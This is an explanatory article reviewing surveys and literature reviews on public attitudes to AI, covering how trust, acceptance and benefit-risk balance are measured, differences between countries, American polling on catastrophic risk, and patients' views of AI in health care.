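# Public attitudes to AI: what reviews of surveys find about perceived benefits and risks, by area of use

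## How surveys measure attitudes to AI and how reviews combine them

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are the favourable or unfavourable views that ordinary people hold of the technology and its uses, such as reading cancer scans, driving cars or sorting job applications. Pollsters, universities, governments, think tanks and companies have surveyed these views since the mid-2010s, and the number of surveys keeps growing. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies covering 2014 to 2023, which a lab at Purdue University built with researchers elsewhere. Survey questions vary so much that two surveys of the same country in the same year can give opposite results. The usual remedy is a review, which collects and compares many surveys, but unclear survey questions make a review's findings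 unclear too.

In these surveys, perceived benefits and risks are the good and harm that respondents expect from AI, which may differ from its measured effects.

### Perception, attitude, trust and acceptance

Researchers often use these four words interchangeably. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), the broadest review of the subject, distinguishes between them, and the figures differ depending on which one is measured.

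A perception is a belief about what AI does or will do. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer. That answer is a forecast. Most people who give it are presumably unhappy about it, but the question doesn't measure how they feel.

An attitude is an evaluation for or against something. To measure attitudes to AI, Pew regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

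Trust involves accepting exposure to harm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, in the expectation that it will work properly. The survey measures trust by asking "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by the name of an application, with seven answers from completely unwilling to completely willing. It measures acceptance by asking "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI", again with the application named, and five answers from "not at all" to "completely".

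In the 2024 round of a survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 46% were willing to trust AI and 72% accepted it at least moderately. So at least a quarter of respondents accepted AI without being willing to trust it. Trust and acceptance are correlated (0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the two figures are not interchangeable. The acceptance figure also depends on the cutoff, since the 72% includes 39% who chose the middle answer, "moderately", and only 33% who reported high acceptance.

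Other researchers use "acceptance" to mean people's willingness to use AI themselves, or to have a doctor or an employer use it on them. Dreksler and colleagues warn that approving of a use is weak evidence of this willingness.

Surveys do not use these labels consistently. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, measures "trust" by whether people agree with statements such as that AI will produce accurate output and be safe to use. It counts willingness to rely on AI's information and to share one's own as willingness to adopt AI. Gillespie and colleagues use nearly the same items, but they count willingness to rely and share as trust, and beliefs about accuracy and safety as "trustworthiness" (58% of their respondents considered AI trustworthy). This inconsistency carries over into reviews. Biały and colleagues keep each source's own terms when reporting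 findings. They found the word "trust" more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it.

### Three ways of asking about the balance

One way to find out whether people think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks is to ask about each separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, did this with the Alan Turing Institute in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run in October and November 2024. The researchers invited a random selection of people from a standing panel, received answers from 3,513 UK residents and weighted them to match the population, which makes the sample representative. For each of eight uses of AI, they asked how beneficial respondents thought it was and, separately, how concerned they were about it.

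For facial recognition in policing, 91% of respondents saw a benefit and 39% were concerned. Those add up to 130%, so at least 30% of respondents must have given both answers. A person can believe that the software will find wanted criminals faster than officers can (89% picked speed from a list of possible benefits) and also fear that its mistakes will get innocent people accused (54% picked that from a list of concerns). These views are compatible because the benefit and the harm would fall on different people on different occasions. More people picked false accusations from the list than called themselves concerned about the technology at all, so picking a worry from a list may not amount to much concern.

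To get a single figure for each use of AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute subtracts each person's concern rating from their benefit rating and averages the results. Facial recognition scored 1.17, while mental health chatbots scored −0.56, meaning that concern outweighed benefit. This method doesn't distinguish mixed feelings from indifference, because someone who finds a use both very beneficial and very worrying gets a zero, as does someone who sees no benefit and has no concern.

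Surveys that report benefits and concerns side by side need the same care. The annual *Public Engagement Survey* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found between November 2025 and March 2026 that 47% saw easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI, the most commonly chosen benefit, and that 74% were concerned about inaccurate information. One person can hold both views, so the gap between these figures doesn't show that more people oppose AI than support it.

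The second approach, a forced choice, makes respondents weigh the two sides themselves, as in Pew's question about concern and excitement. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. A question like this is short and easy to repeat, so it is good for tracking change over time. Pew reworded it after the first round in 2021, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the share of concerned respondents hardly changed between that round and the next. The question doesn't measure strength of feeling, so the 37% will include both people with strong hopes and strong fears and people who have barely thought about AI.

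The share of people who choose the middle answer also affects how a result reads. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Leaving out that last group would make opinion look mostly negative. In May 2023, the same office asked people to score AI's impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and more people gave a positive score (41%) than a negative one (27%). Perhaps the word "risks" makes people think of dangers in a way that "impact" does not.

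The third approach asks how comfortable people would be with a named use, without asking them to weigh benefits against risks. Stai and colleagues (2020), in a survey that Biały and colleagues review, put such questions to 264 visitors at a US state fair (a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to reach). They found that 55% were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery, but also that 88% wrongly believed surgical robots already operated on their own in normal practice. Asking about a named use is closer to a real decision than asking about "AI", but respondents still answer about whatever they picture. The answers also don't show why people are uncomfortable, since one person may expect a botched operation while another would simply prefer a human surgeon.

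Separate ratings are the most informative of the three for comparing benefits and risks across areas of use. They also take longer to administer, which is probably part of why single questions remain so common.

### Kinds of review

In a systematic review, researchers set down their question, search terms and rules for including studies, then screen the studies they find. This lets other people check the procedure and makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit an argument. Beets and colleagues (2023), for example, systematically reviewed eleven studies of American opinion on AI in health care. A systematic review cannot repair a badly worded survey question or produce one overall figure from studies that measured different things. It also stops at the date of its search, which matters because opinion on AI can change quickly. The share of Americans in Pew Research Center's surveys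 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023, and a review can easily take that long to get from search to publication.

A scoping review can show which uses of AI researchers have studied, in which countries and by what methods, and so where there is hardly any evidence. It usually does not pool results, and many scoping reviews do not grade the quality of the studies they include. A finding that appears in 20 papers may therefore still be unreliable, for example because all 20 surveys asked the same leading question.

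Rapid reviews limit the search to meet a deadline, often a political one. This gives policymakers usable evidence while it can still affect a decision, but nobody knows what a fuller search would have found.

A meta-analysis is a calculation, and researchers often attach one to a systematic review. Each study first has to yield an effect size, a number on a common scale. A frequent choice is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers):

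d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose respondents rate their acceptance from 1 to 7, the average is 4.5 for one use of AI and 4.0 for another, and the standard deviation is 1. Then the effect size, d, is 0.5. The analysts average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies, and estimate how much the true effect varies between studies. If it varies a lot, they can test whether the country, the year or the type of AI explains the variation.

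A meta-analysis is the only kind of review that can estimate how large a difference is across a whole literature. But it needs comparable measurements, and there is no sensible way to average Pew's 52% with a net benefit score of 1.17. An average d also does not show how many people favour AI, because two uses can differ by half a standard deviation when the public likes both or dislikes both. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no meta-analysis of public opinion on AI as a whole, although researchers had pooled studies of particular applications.

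### The broadest review and two narrower ones

Biały and colleagues, at the University of Manchester, searched Google Scholar and Crossref (an index of scholarly publications) in January 2025 using four search strings. Three combined "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "public perception", "public opinions" or "public attitudes". The fourth combined "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with the words "public" and "trust". The searches returned more than 1,000 items.

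Each item then got a relevance score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these features:

- AI in the title
- "public perception", "public opinions" or "public attitudes" in the title
- AI in the abstract
- "perception", "opinions" or "attitudes" in the abstract
- both "public" and "trust" in the title

The reviewers ranked the items by score, read the abstracts of the high-ranking ones and removed purely technical papers, including some on "robotic perception", which is about what a robot's sensors pick up. This left about 150 items. The reviewers then checked those papers' reference lists for relevant work the search had missed, which added roughly 100 more. They finished in mid-March with 251 items from 2011 to 2025.

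The review, which came out in September 2025, recorded details of every item that included the country, the method, the area of use, the overall attitude (positive, negative or mixed) and a quality score from 1 to 5. It compares the findings in prose and does not pool them statistically.

More than half of the 251 items date from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% rely on surveys, and another 12% on survey experiments, in which researchers vary the wording or the scenario at random to see what changes the answers. The rest include interviews, analyses of news and social media, theoretical papers and earlier reviews. The United States is the subject of 28%, far ahead of Germany (10%), the United Kingdom (9%) and China (8%). The topics break down like this:

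| Topic | Papers | Share of the 251 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 99 | 39% |
| Security | 29 | 12% |
| Health care | 26 | 10% |
| Public administration | 21 | 8% |
| Automated decision-making | 18 | 7% |
| Education | 17 | 7% |
| AI ethics and governance | 17 | 7% |
| Generative AI | 16 | 6% |
| Robotics | 14 | 6% |
| Business | 10 | 4% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 10 | 4% |
| Art and design | 8 | 3% |

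The paper counts add up to 285 because the reviewers entered some papers under several topics. The small number for self-driving vehicles is probably partly due to the search strings, which would not have matched a paper about "driverless cars" that never mentions AI. The largest group of papers provides the least information about any particular use. In an earlier, non-systematic review, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) wrote that a central flaw of such surveys is that they often don't specify how or where anyone would use the AI, and suspected that the answers might reflect a general level of trust.

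The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* is a rapid review published in October 2023, timed for the UK government's AI Safety Summit the following month. Most of its evidence is British. It draws on 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative exercises (in which a mixed group of citizens hears evidence and debates the issue), six interview or focus-group studies and one peer-research study carried out by members of the public.

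Dreksler and colleagues describe their overview, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in January 2025, as non-systematic. It mainly covers surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom, grouped under six themes that range from awareness of AI to views on specific applications. It also uses the Purdue database to describe how researchers ask their questions, and finds that 88% of the questions are about what people think about AI and only 4% are about what they feel.

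## Attitudes to AI in general and across countries

### The benefits and harms people expect

When researchers ask about AI without naming a use, people give much the same answers in most countries. Biały and colleagues reviewed 29 such studies, published between 2016 and 2025. The most commonly mentioned benefits are efficiency, saved time, fewer errors and better public services. In a British survey published in 2018, 45% of respondents said they would use AI to save time and 29% to reduce errors. The most common concerns are job losses, privacy, security and machines acting outside human control.

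Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed people in 47 countries, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. They asked how far people expected each of 12 benefits from AI and how concerned they were about each of 13 harms. Cybersecurity was the most common concern, with 85% at least moderately concerned, followed by the loss of human contact (83%). Job loss concerned 80%, and bias came last at 68%. People tend to worry about everything on a list like this, so the order is more informative than the percentages. The order of concern also differed from that of experience, as more people had experienced or seen a loss of human contact because of AI (55%) than a security problem (44%).

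People also rate AI's benefits for processes (speed, cost, innovation) higher than its benefits for people (better decisions, better outcomes). Biały and colleagues report this as a general pattern, but their only source is the 2022 round of the Melbourne survey. The 2024 round gave a similar order, though the gaps were modest. In that round, 89% expected AI to cut the time spent on repetitive tasks, a little over 80% expected better outcomes for people, and 74% expected more fairness. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, provides independent support. In that survey, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, while 6% said chatbots helped their relationships and 7% said they hurt them.

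### The balance of opinion in 2025 and 2026

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 25 countries to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more excited did not exceed 30% in any country.

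Gillespie and colleagues had got a more positive result a few months earlier by asking how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". Of their respondents, 42% thought the benefits were greater, 32% thought the risks were greater and 26% thought they were balanced. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because 68% of Gillespie's respondents felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so many must have felt both. The 42% also includes people who thought the benefits were only slightly greater, and it combines answers about AI in general with answers about generative AI, health care and human resources.

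American polls from 2026 lean towards pessimism. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports a much higher negative share, with 53% thinking AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thinking it would do more good than harm.

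Most of the gap between Pew's 31% and Quinnipiac's 53% probably comes from the answer options. Pew let people say that the effect on them would be equally positive and negative (27%) or that they were not sure (19%), whereas only 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, the negative shares were close (57% in the Pew survey and 61% in the Quinnipiac poll), even though the two questions also differed in wording and time frame.

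Outside the United States, the newest figures come from an annual survey that the polling company Ipsos runs in about 30 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that nearly equal numbers of people are excited and nervous about AI, and that they are often the same people.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Pew's American series is the best place to look for an effect of ChatGPT, because it began before OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. McClain and Park give the full run, in percentages of US adults:

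| Year | More concerned | More excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the time of the 2022 round, so that round is close to a baseline. Concern had jumped by the following August and has barely moved since. (The level total hides some movement by age: concern has grown among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64.)

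News coverage and the public warnings that AI researchers issued in the first half of 2023 are likelier causes of that jump than first-hand experience of ChatGPT, though yearly surveys can't separate the effects of the coverage and the warnings. According to Gottfried and colleagues, only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, too few for their experience to explain much of the jump. The share had reached 44% by February 2026, with some changes in the wording of the question, but overall concern had not risen with it.

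The Melbourne team also surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again two years later. The share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. It fell in 15 of the 17 countries, with the largest drop in Brazil, from 71% to 44%. The share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. In most countries people expected as much benefit from AI as before, but concern about the risks increased in nine countries and decreased in none.

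By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, shows that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos polled, more people thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in 2025 than in 2022. The questions may partly explain the difference. Ipsos asks about "products and services" that use AI, which could bring to mind a translation app, whereas the Melbourne questions mention risks and cover uses such as hiring. The countries and dates differ too. Dreksler and colleagues, writing in January 2025, found the evidence on the direction of change mixed and criticised the lack of high-quality tracking studies. There is strong evidence that concern has risen in the United States, but these surveys do not establish a worldwide turn against AI since ChatGPT.

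### Which countries are more favourable

Attitudes to AI already differed between countries before ChatGPT was released. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) studied 142 countries and found that people in China were among the most optimistic about technology. Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in eight countries and found that those in India and Nigeria often associated AI with modernisation and progress. Biały and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that people in Western and Northern countries worry more about harm from AI than people in South and East Asia.

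The Melbourne figures from 2024 fit this. In emerging economies (as the International Monetary Fund classifies them), half of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought the benefits were greater and 37% thought the risks were. English-speaking countries ranked near the bottom: Australia was last at 30%, with New Zealand at 31%, Canada at 32% and Ireland at 33%. But the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden also ranked low. Ipsos reports for 2026 that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

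The table compares the Pew and Melbourne surveys to show how much of the pattern holds when people are asked a different question. The first four columns of figures are from Pew in 2025, and the fourth is what remains after adding up the other three. The last column is the share of people in the Melbourne survey who thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

| Country | More concerned (%) | Both equally (%) | More excited (%) | None of these (%) | Benefits outweigh risks (%) |
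|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 35 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 | 30 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 44 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 37 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 | 32 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | 51 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 37 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 74 |
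| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 | 42 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 49 |

People in the United States, Australia and Canada appear wary in both surveys, and South Koreans appear favourable in both. The evidence for many of the other countries is less firm. Brazilians are nearly as concerned as Americans in the Pew survey, but more likely than average to see more benefit than risk in the Melbourne one. Swedes are among the most excited people in the Pew survey but among the least convinced of the benefits in the Melbourne one. India's low level of concern is partly due to people not giving an opinion, since a quarter of Indians chose none of the three answers. Those who did choose were slightly more likely to be mainly concerned than mainly excited. South Korea and Israel were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than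 mainly concerned.

### Possible reasons for the differences

Income is the explanation with the most data behind it. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, plotted Ipsos results from Stanford's 2025 AI Index against national income. Every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, and the most cautious countries were rich. The site also cites a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. Some rich countries, such as Singapore, are exceptions. The Pew results also fit the pattern less well, since Brazil and Greece (47% mainly concerned) were far more worried than Germany or Japan.

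One suggested explanation for why attitudes vary with national income is that AI fills gaps in poorer countries, for instance where doctors are scarce, and threatens existing arrangements in richer ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) favour a version of this in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, and their data support it fairly well. The two groups of countries differed mostly on benefits. People in emerging economies were more likely to have experienced or seen benefits from AI (82%, against 65% in advanced economies), but the two groups were about equally concerned about harms (78% and 79%).

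Greater awareness of AI does not seem to explain concern about it in richer countries. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. But in Japan 53% had heard a lot and only 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. Within countries, too, less educated people are generally both less aware of AI and more worried about it.

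The evidence that media coverage explains differences in attitudes between countries comes mainly from China. Biały and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and optimism about AI and hardly any mention of risk. Experiments show that coverage can influence opinion. In a 2021 survey experiment, Americans who saw AI presented as technological progress were more supportive of related policies than those who saw it presented as a risk. It is less clear that coverage explains the differences between countries. A study of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021 found that 86% portrayed AI positively, yet Germans in the 2024 Melbourne survey were less likely than average to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Testing the explanation would require measuring coverage and opinion in the same way in many countries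 at once, which none of these studies did.

Trust in institutions goes along with favourable attitudes to AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 72% in Israel, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Indonesia is an exception, with 74% trusting their country but 32% mainly concerned about AI and 14% mainly excited. Across the Melbourne sample, people who thought AI regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67). But 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most can't have been judging the rules, and the correlation doesn't show that good rules produce trust. Respondents were more likely expressing a general confidence, or lack of it, in the people in charge. That confidence could affect their view of AI, or both could come from a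 generally optimistic outlook.

A tendency to agree with survey statements, which may vary between countries, can't be the main reason people in emerging economies appear keener on AI. It would also make them appear more fearful of AI, but their concern about harms matches that of people in advanced economies, and fewer of them feel worried (56% against 64%). Indians were also the least likely of all 47 nationalities surveyed to agree that AI needs regulation, at 48%.

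A preference for middle answers is harder to rule out as an explanation, since 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Such a preference would reduce both the share who are mainly concerned and the share who are mainly excited. Among people who chose one or the other, 58% of South Koreans were mainly excited, compared with 36% of Japanese and 17% of Americans, so South Korea and Japan still appear more favourable than the United States.

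Differences between the survey samples may matter more than differences in respondents' answers. The Melbourne team surveyed everyone online, and half of its total sample had a university education. Pew interviewed people in person in India, Nigeria, Brazil and seven other countries. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI regularly, and India had one of the highest levels of use. In Pew's survey, fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so the two surveys clearly reached different groups of people. Pew also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, so an online survey will tend to overstate enthusiasm, especially in countries where many people are offline. Gillespie and colleagues report that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remains after they control for age and education,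 but such controls cannot supply the opinions of people an online survey leaves out. Nigeria's 74% is presumably higher than it would be if the sample had included more people without a good internet connection.

### Catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Biały and colleagues did not systematically include studies of public attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence (AI that would far surpass them). They say the research they collected almost never covered these topics, but they think such ideas may well affect how people see existing AI. They report one early result, from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), that 34% of Americans thought highly advanced AI would be harmful, including 12% who feared a catastrophe.

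American pollsters now often ask about AI as a threat to human survival. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could pose such a threat. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll from the same month in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

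This 73% is not comparable with the earlier 12%, because Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected to happen, while Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned about something that could happen. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred might reasonably be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. More people chose human misuse (52%) than AI agents (33%).

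People agree more about what to do. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives almost the same figure from an AP-NORC poll published in October, in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. Most people do not want a halt, however. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Superintelligence may be an exception, as *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building it.

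Support for safety rules is higher still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But such questions are easy to agree with, because the roughly two thirds of Americans who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see a slowdown as a drawback. The demand for independent standards makes sense, given that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 67% in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

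All of these polls on catastrophic risk are American. The Melbourne survey of people in 47 countries covered 13 possible harms, but not human extinction or losing control of AI systems. It is therefore hard to say how widely people outside the United States share these fears.

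## Health care

People tend to be more favourable to medical AI than to AI in general. In November 2021, 18% of US adults told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, but 40% were excited about the idea of AI programs diagnosing medical problems and 35% were concerned. The medical figures come from a review by Beets, Newman and colleagues (2023), *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Approval usually depends on a doctor staying in charge, and much of the research since that review has examined how strongly people insist on this.

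### Six reviews

The oldest of the six main reviews, by Young and colleagues (2021), covers both patients and the general public. The review by Beets and colleagues includes only nationally representative surveys of Americans, conducted between 2014 and 2021. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Kuppanda, 2026) covers AI that reads scans and other medical images. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers what makes adult patients more or less willing to accept medical AI. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only qualitative research, such as interviews, to identify patients' worries. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento,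 Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) maps the research on trust.

| Review | Search | Studies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | To September 2020 | 23 | Positive attitudes with many reservations, and a preference for human supervision |
| Beets and colleagues | To February 2022 | 11 | Americans expect medicine to benefit, but are wary of AI making decisions and of losing control of their data |
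| Kuppanda | To August 2025 | 59 | Human involvement is the factor that studies most often link to acceptance |
| Shi and colleagues | To December 2025 | 61 | Acceptance depends mainly on how useful and how easy to use patients expect AI to be |
| Hou and colleagues | To March 2026 | 25 | Patients' worries range from privacy and errors to unequal access and the replacement of staff |
| Godinho Nascimento and colleagues | Papers from 2022 to 2024 | 41 | People trust AI more when it supports health professionals than when it replaces them |

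Four of the reviews directly support the view that people welcome AI as an assistant but resist AI that works alone. The other two, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Hou and colleagues, are consistent with this view because they list reduced contact with doctors among the main barriers and worries.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviews share some of their studies. Kuppanda, Shi and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues all include the same interviews with 20 radiology patients in the Dutch city of Groningen in 2018. The number of papers supporting the finding also varies widely between reviews. Kuppanda counted 48 of 59 studies that linked human involvement to acceptance, whereas Godinho Nascimento and colleagues identified presenting AI as a support tool as a theme in only three of 41 papers. These counts show how often researchers reported a factor, not how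 strongly it influenced people. They also depend on what researchers asked about. For example, a questionnaire with five items about doctors and none about waiting times cannot show whether waiting times matter.

Most of the studies asked about hypothetical or loosely described AI systems (17 of the 23 in Young and colleagues' review and 49 of the 59 in Kuppanda's review of imaging studies). In the other ten imaging studies, patients saw results from a real AI system or had a clinician who used one. The same five factors came up most often in both groups of imaging studies. This is some evidence that the findings about hypothetical systems also apply to real ones, though ten studies is a small number.

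The later reviews give more detail on when patients would give up some human involvement. According to Kuppanda, patients consider accuracy necessary, but it doesn't outweigh their wish for a human to be involved. Some would accept AI working alone in return for a shorter wait or a lower cost, while others would wait longer to keep a doctor involved. Shi and colleagues add complicated operation and high costs to the barriers. They found that clear rules on data, understandable decisions and better communication with clinicians make patients more willing to use AI.

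In their review covering 528 participants, Hou and colleagues found that patients fear data leaks and losing control of their health records. Patients also doubt that AI is accurate, and they dislike "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow. Some expect less empathy and less face-to-face time, or don't know who would be responsible for a mistake. Others worry that biased systems will serve some groups badly, or that AI will replace staff. Interviews can't show how common each worry is. The reviewers concluded that many of the worries have a basis in fact. If so, explaining the technology better won't be enough to remove them.

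Godinho Nascimento and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust in medical AI to find out whom or what people were trusting. Twenty-eight of the papers measured trust in the algorithm, and only a few covered trust in the people or organisations behind it. About half didn't define trust. In one of the studies, people trusted AI less than a human expert but more than a human novice. In another, some people preferred to give sensitive information to AI because they thought a doctor was more likely to misuse it or handle it carelessly.

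### Hospital patients in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals between February and November 2023. The questionnaire was available in 26 languages, and hospital staff handed it out and displayed it in places such as waiting rooms. About half of the patients were visiting radiology departments. This was a convenience sample, so the percentages describe patients willing to fill in a form and may not hold for patients in general.

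Of these patients, 57.6% viewed the use of AI in medicine positively, about 10% viewed it negatively, and the rest were neutral. Fewer (43.6%) had much or very much trust in AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. About 62% were concerned that AI would reduce contact between doctors and patients, and the same share were concerned that it could replace doctors. Smaller shares were concerned about higher costs (57%) and the protection of personal data (53%).

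The researchers asked patients who should make a diagnosis if AI were about as accurate as doctors. Most (72.9%) wanted AI and doctors to diagnose together, with the doctor making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, and 2.5% wanted AI to have the final say. The rest wanted doctors to work without AI (6.6%) or AI to work without doctors (4.4%).

If AI and doctors are equally accurate, patients can easily choose to keep the doctor in charge, because doing so doesn't lead to more missed diagnoses. When another question described the AI as "highly accurate", 42.9% of patients said they would trust it to make a vital decision for them. Only about 20% had wanted AI to have equal or greater authority in diagnosis, so at least a fifth of the patients must have preferred a doctor's final decision but still been willing to trust a highly accurate AI.

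Acceptance of AI working alone also depends on whether people have to choose it over other options. *Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a study of Japanese doctors and the public, cites a German survey by Jutzi and colleagues of people with and without melanoma, in which 94% agreed with using AI to support doctors and 41% agreed with using it as a stand-alone system. That 41% is about nine times the share of hospital patients who picked AI alone from a list of five arrangements, which suggests that many people find AI alone acceptable but very few prefer it.

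Some other results from Busch and colleagues also depend on wording. When patients had to choose, 70.2% preferred a highly accurate AI whose reasoning people can follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they can't. The question didn't specify how much accuracy they would give up, and a patient might accept one extra missed tumour in 10,000 but not one in 50. While 57.6% of patients viewed medical AI positively, 71.4% would rather visit a hospital or practice that uses AI. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients see AI as a sign of a modern hospital. A simpler explanation is that the question about hospitals had no neutral answer, and a third of patients had chosen the neutral answer when asked about medical AI.

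Patients in very poor health were far more likely to view medical AI negatively (55.8%) than those in very good health (6.6%). The researchers suggest this is because people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, and because chronically ill people are more prone to depression and have had more chances to be misdiagnosed.

These explanations are plausible, but the 55.8% comes from only 199 people. More than a quarter of the patients in very poor health were at African hospitals, which supplied 5% of the whole sample, although the analysis allowed for differences between hospitals. Careless answering could also have inflated the figure. If the form listed the answers in the same order as the article, anyone who ticked the first box on every line would count as both in very poor health and extremely negative about AI. Careless answering wouldn't explain the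 whole pattern, since patients in good health were also somewhat less favourable than those in very good health.

### Weighing a doctor's control against accuracy

Ordinary survey questions show that people want both accuracy and a doctor's control, but rarely show which they want more. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, compared the two with a vignette experiment, in which respondents judge short scenarios with randomly varied details. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they surveyed 3,030 members of a panel drawn at random from the population of Germany, with extra members from immigrant groups.

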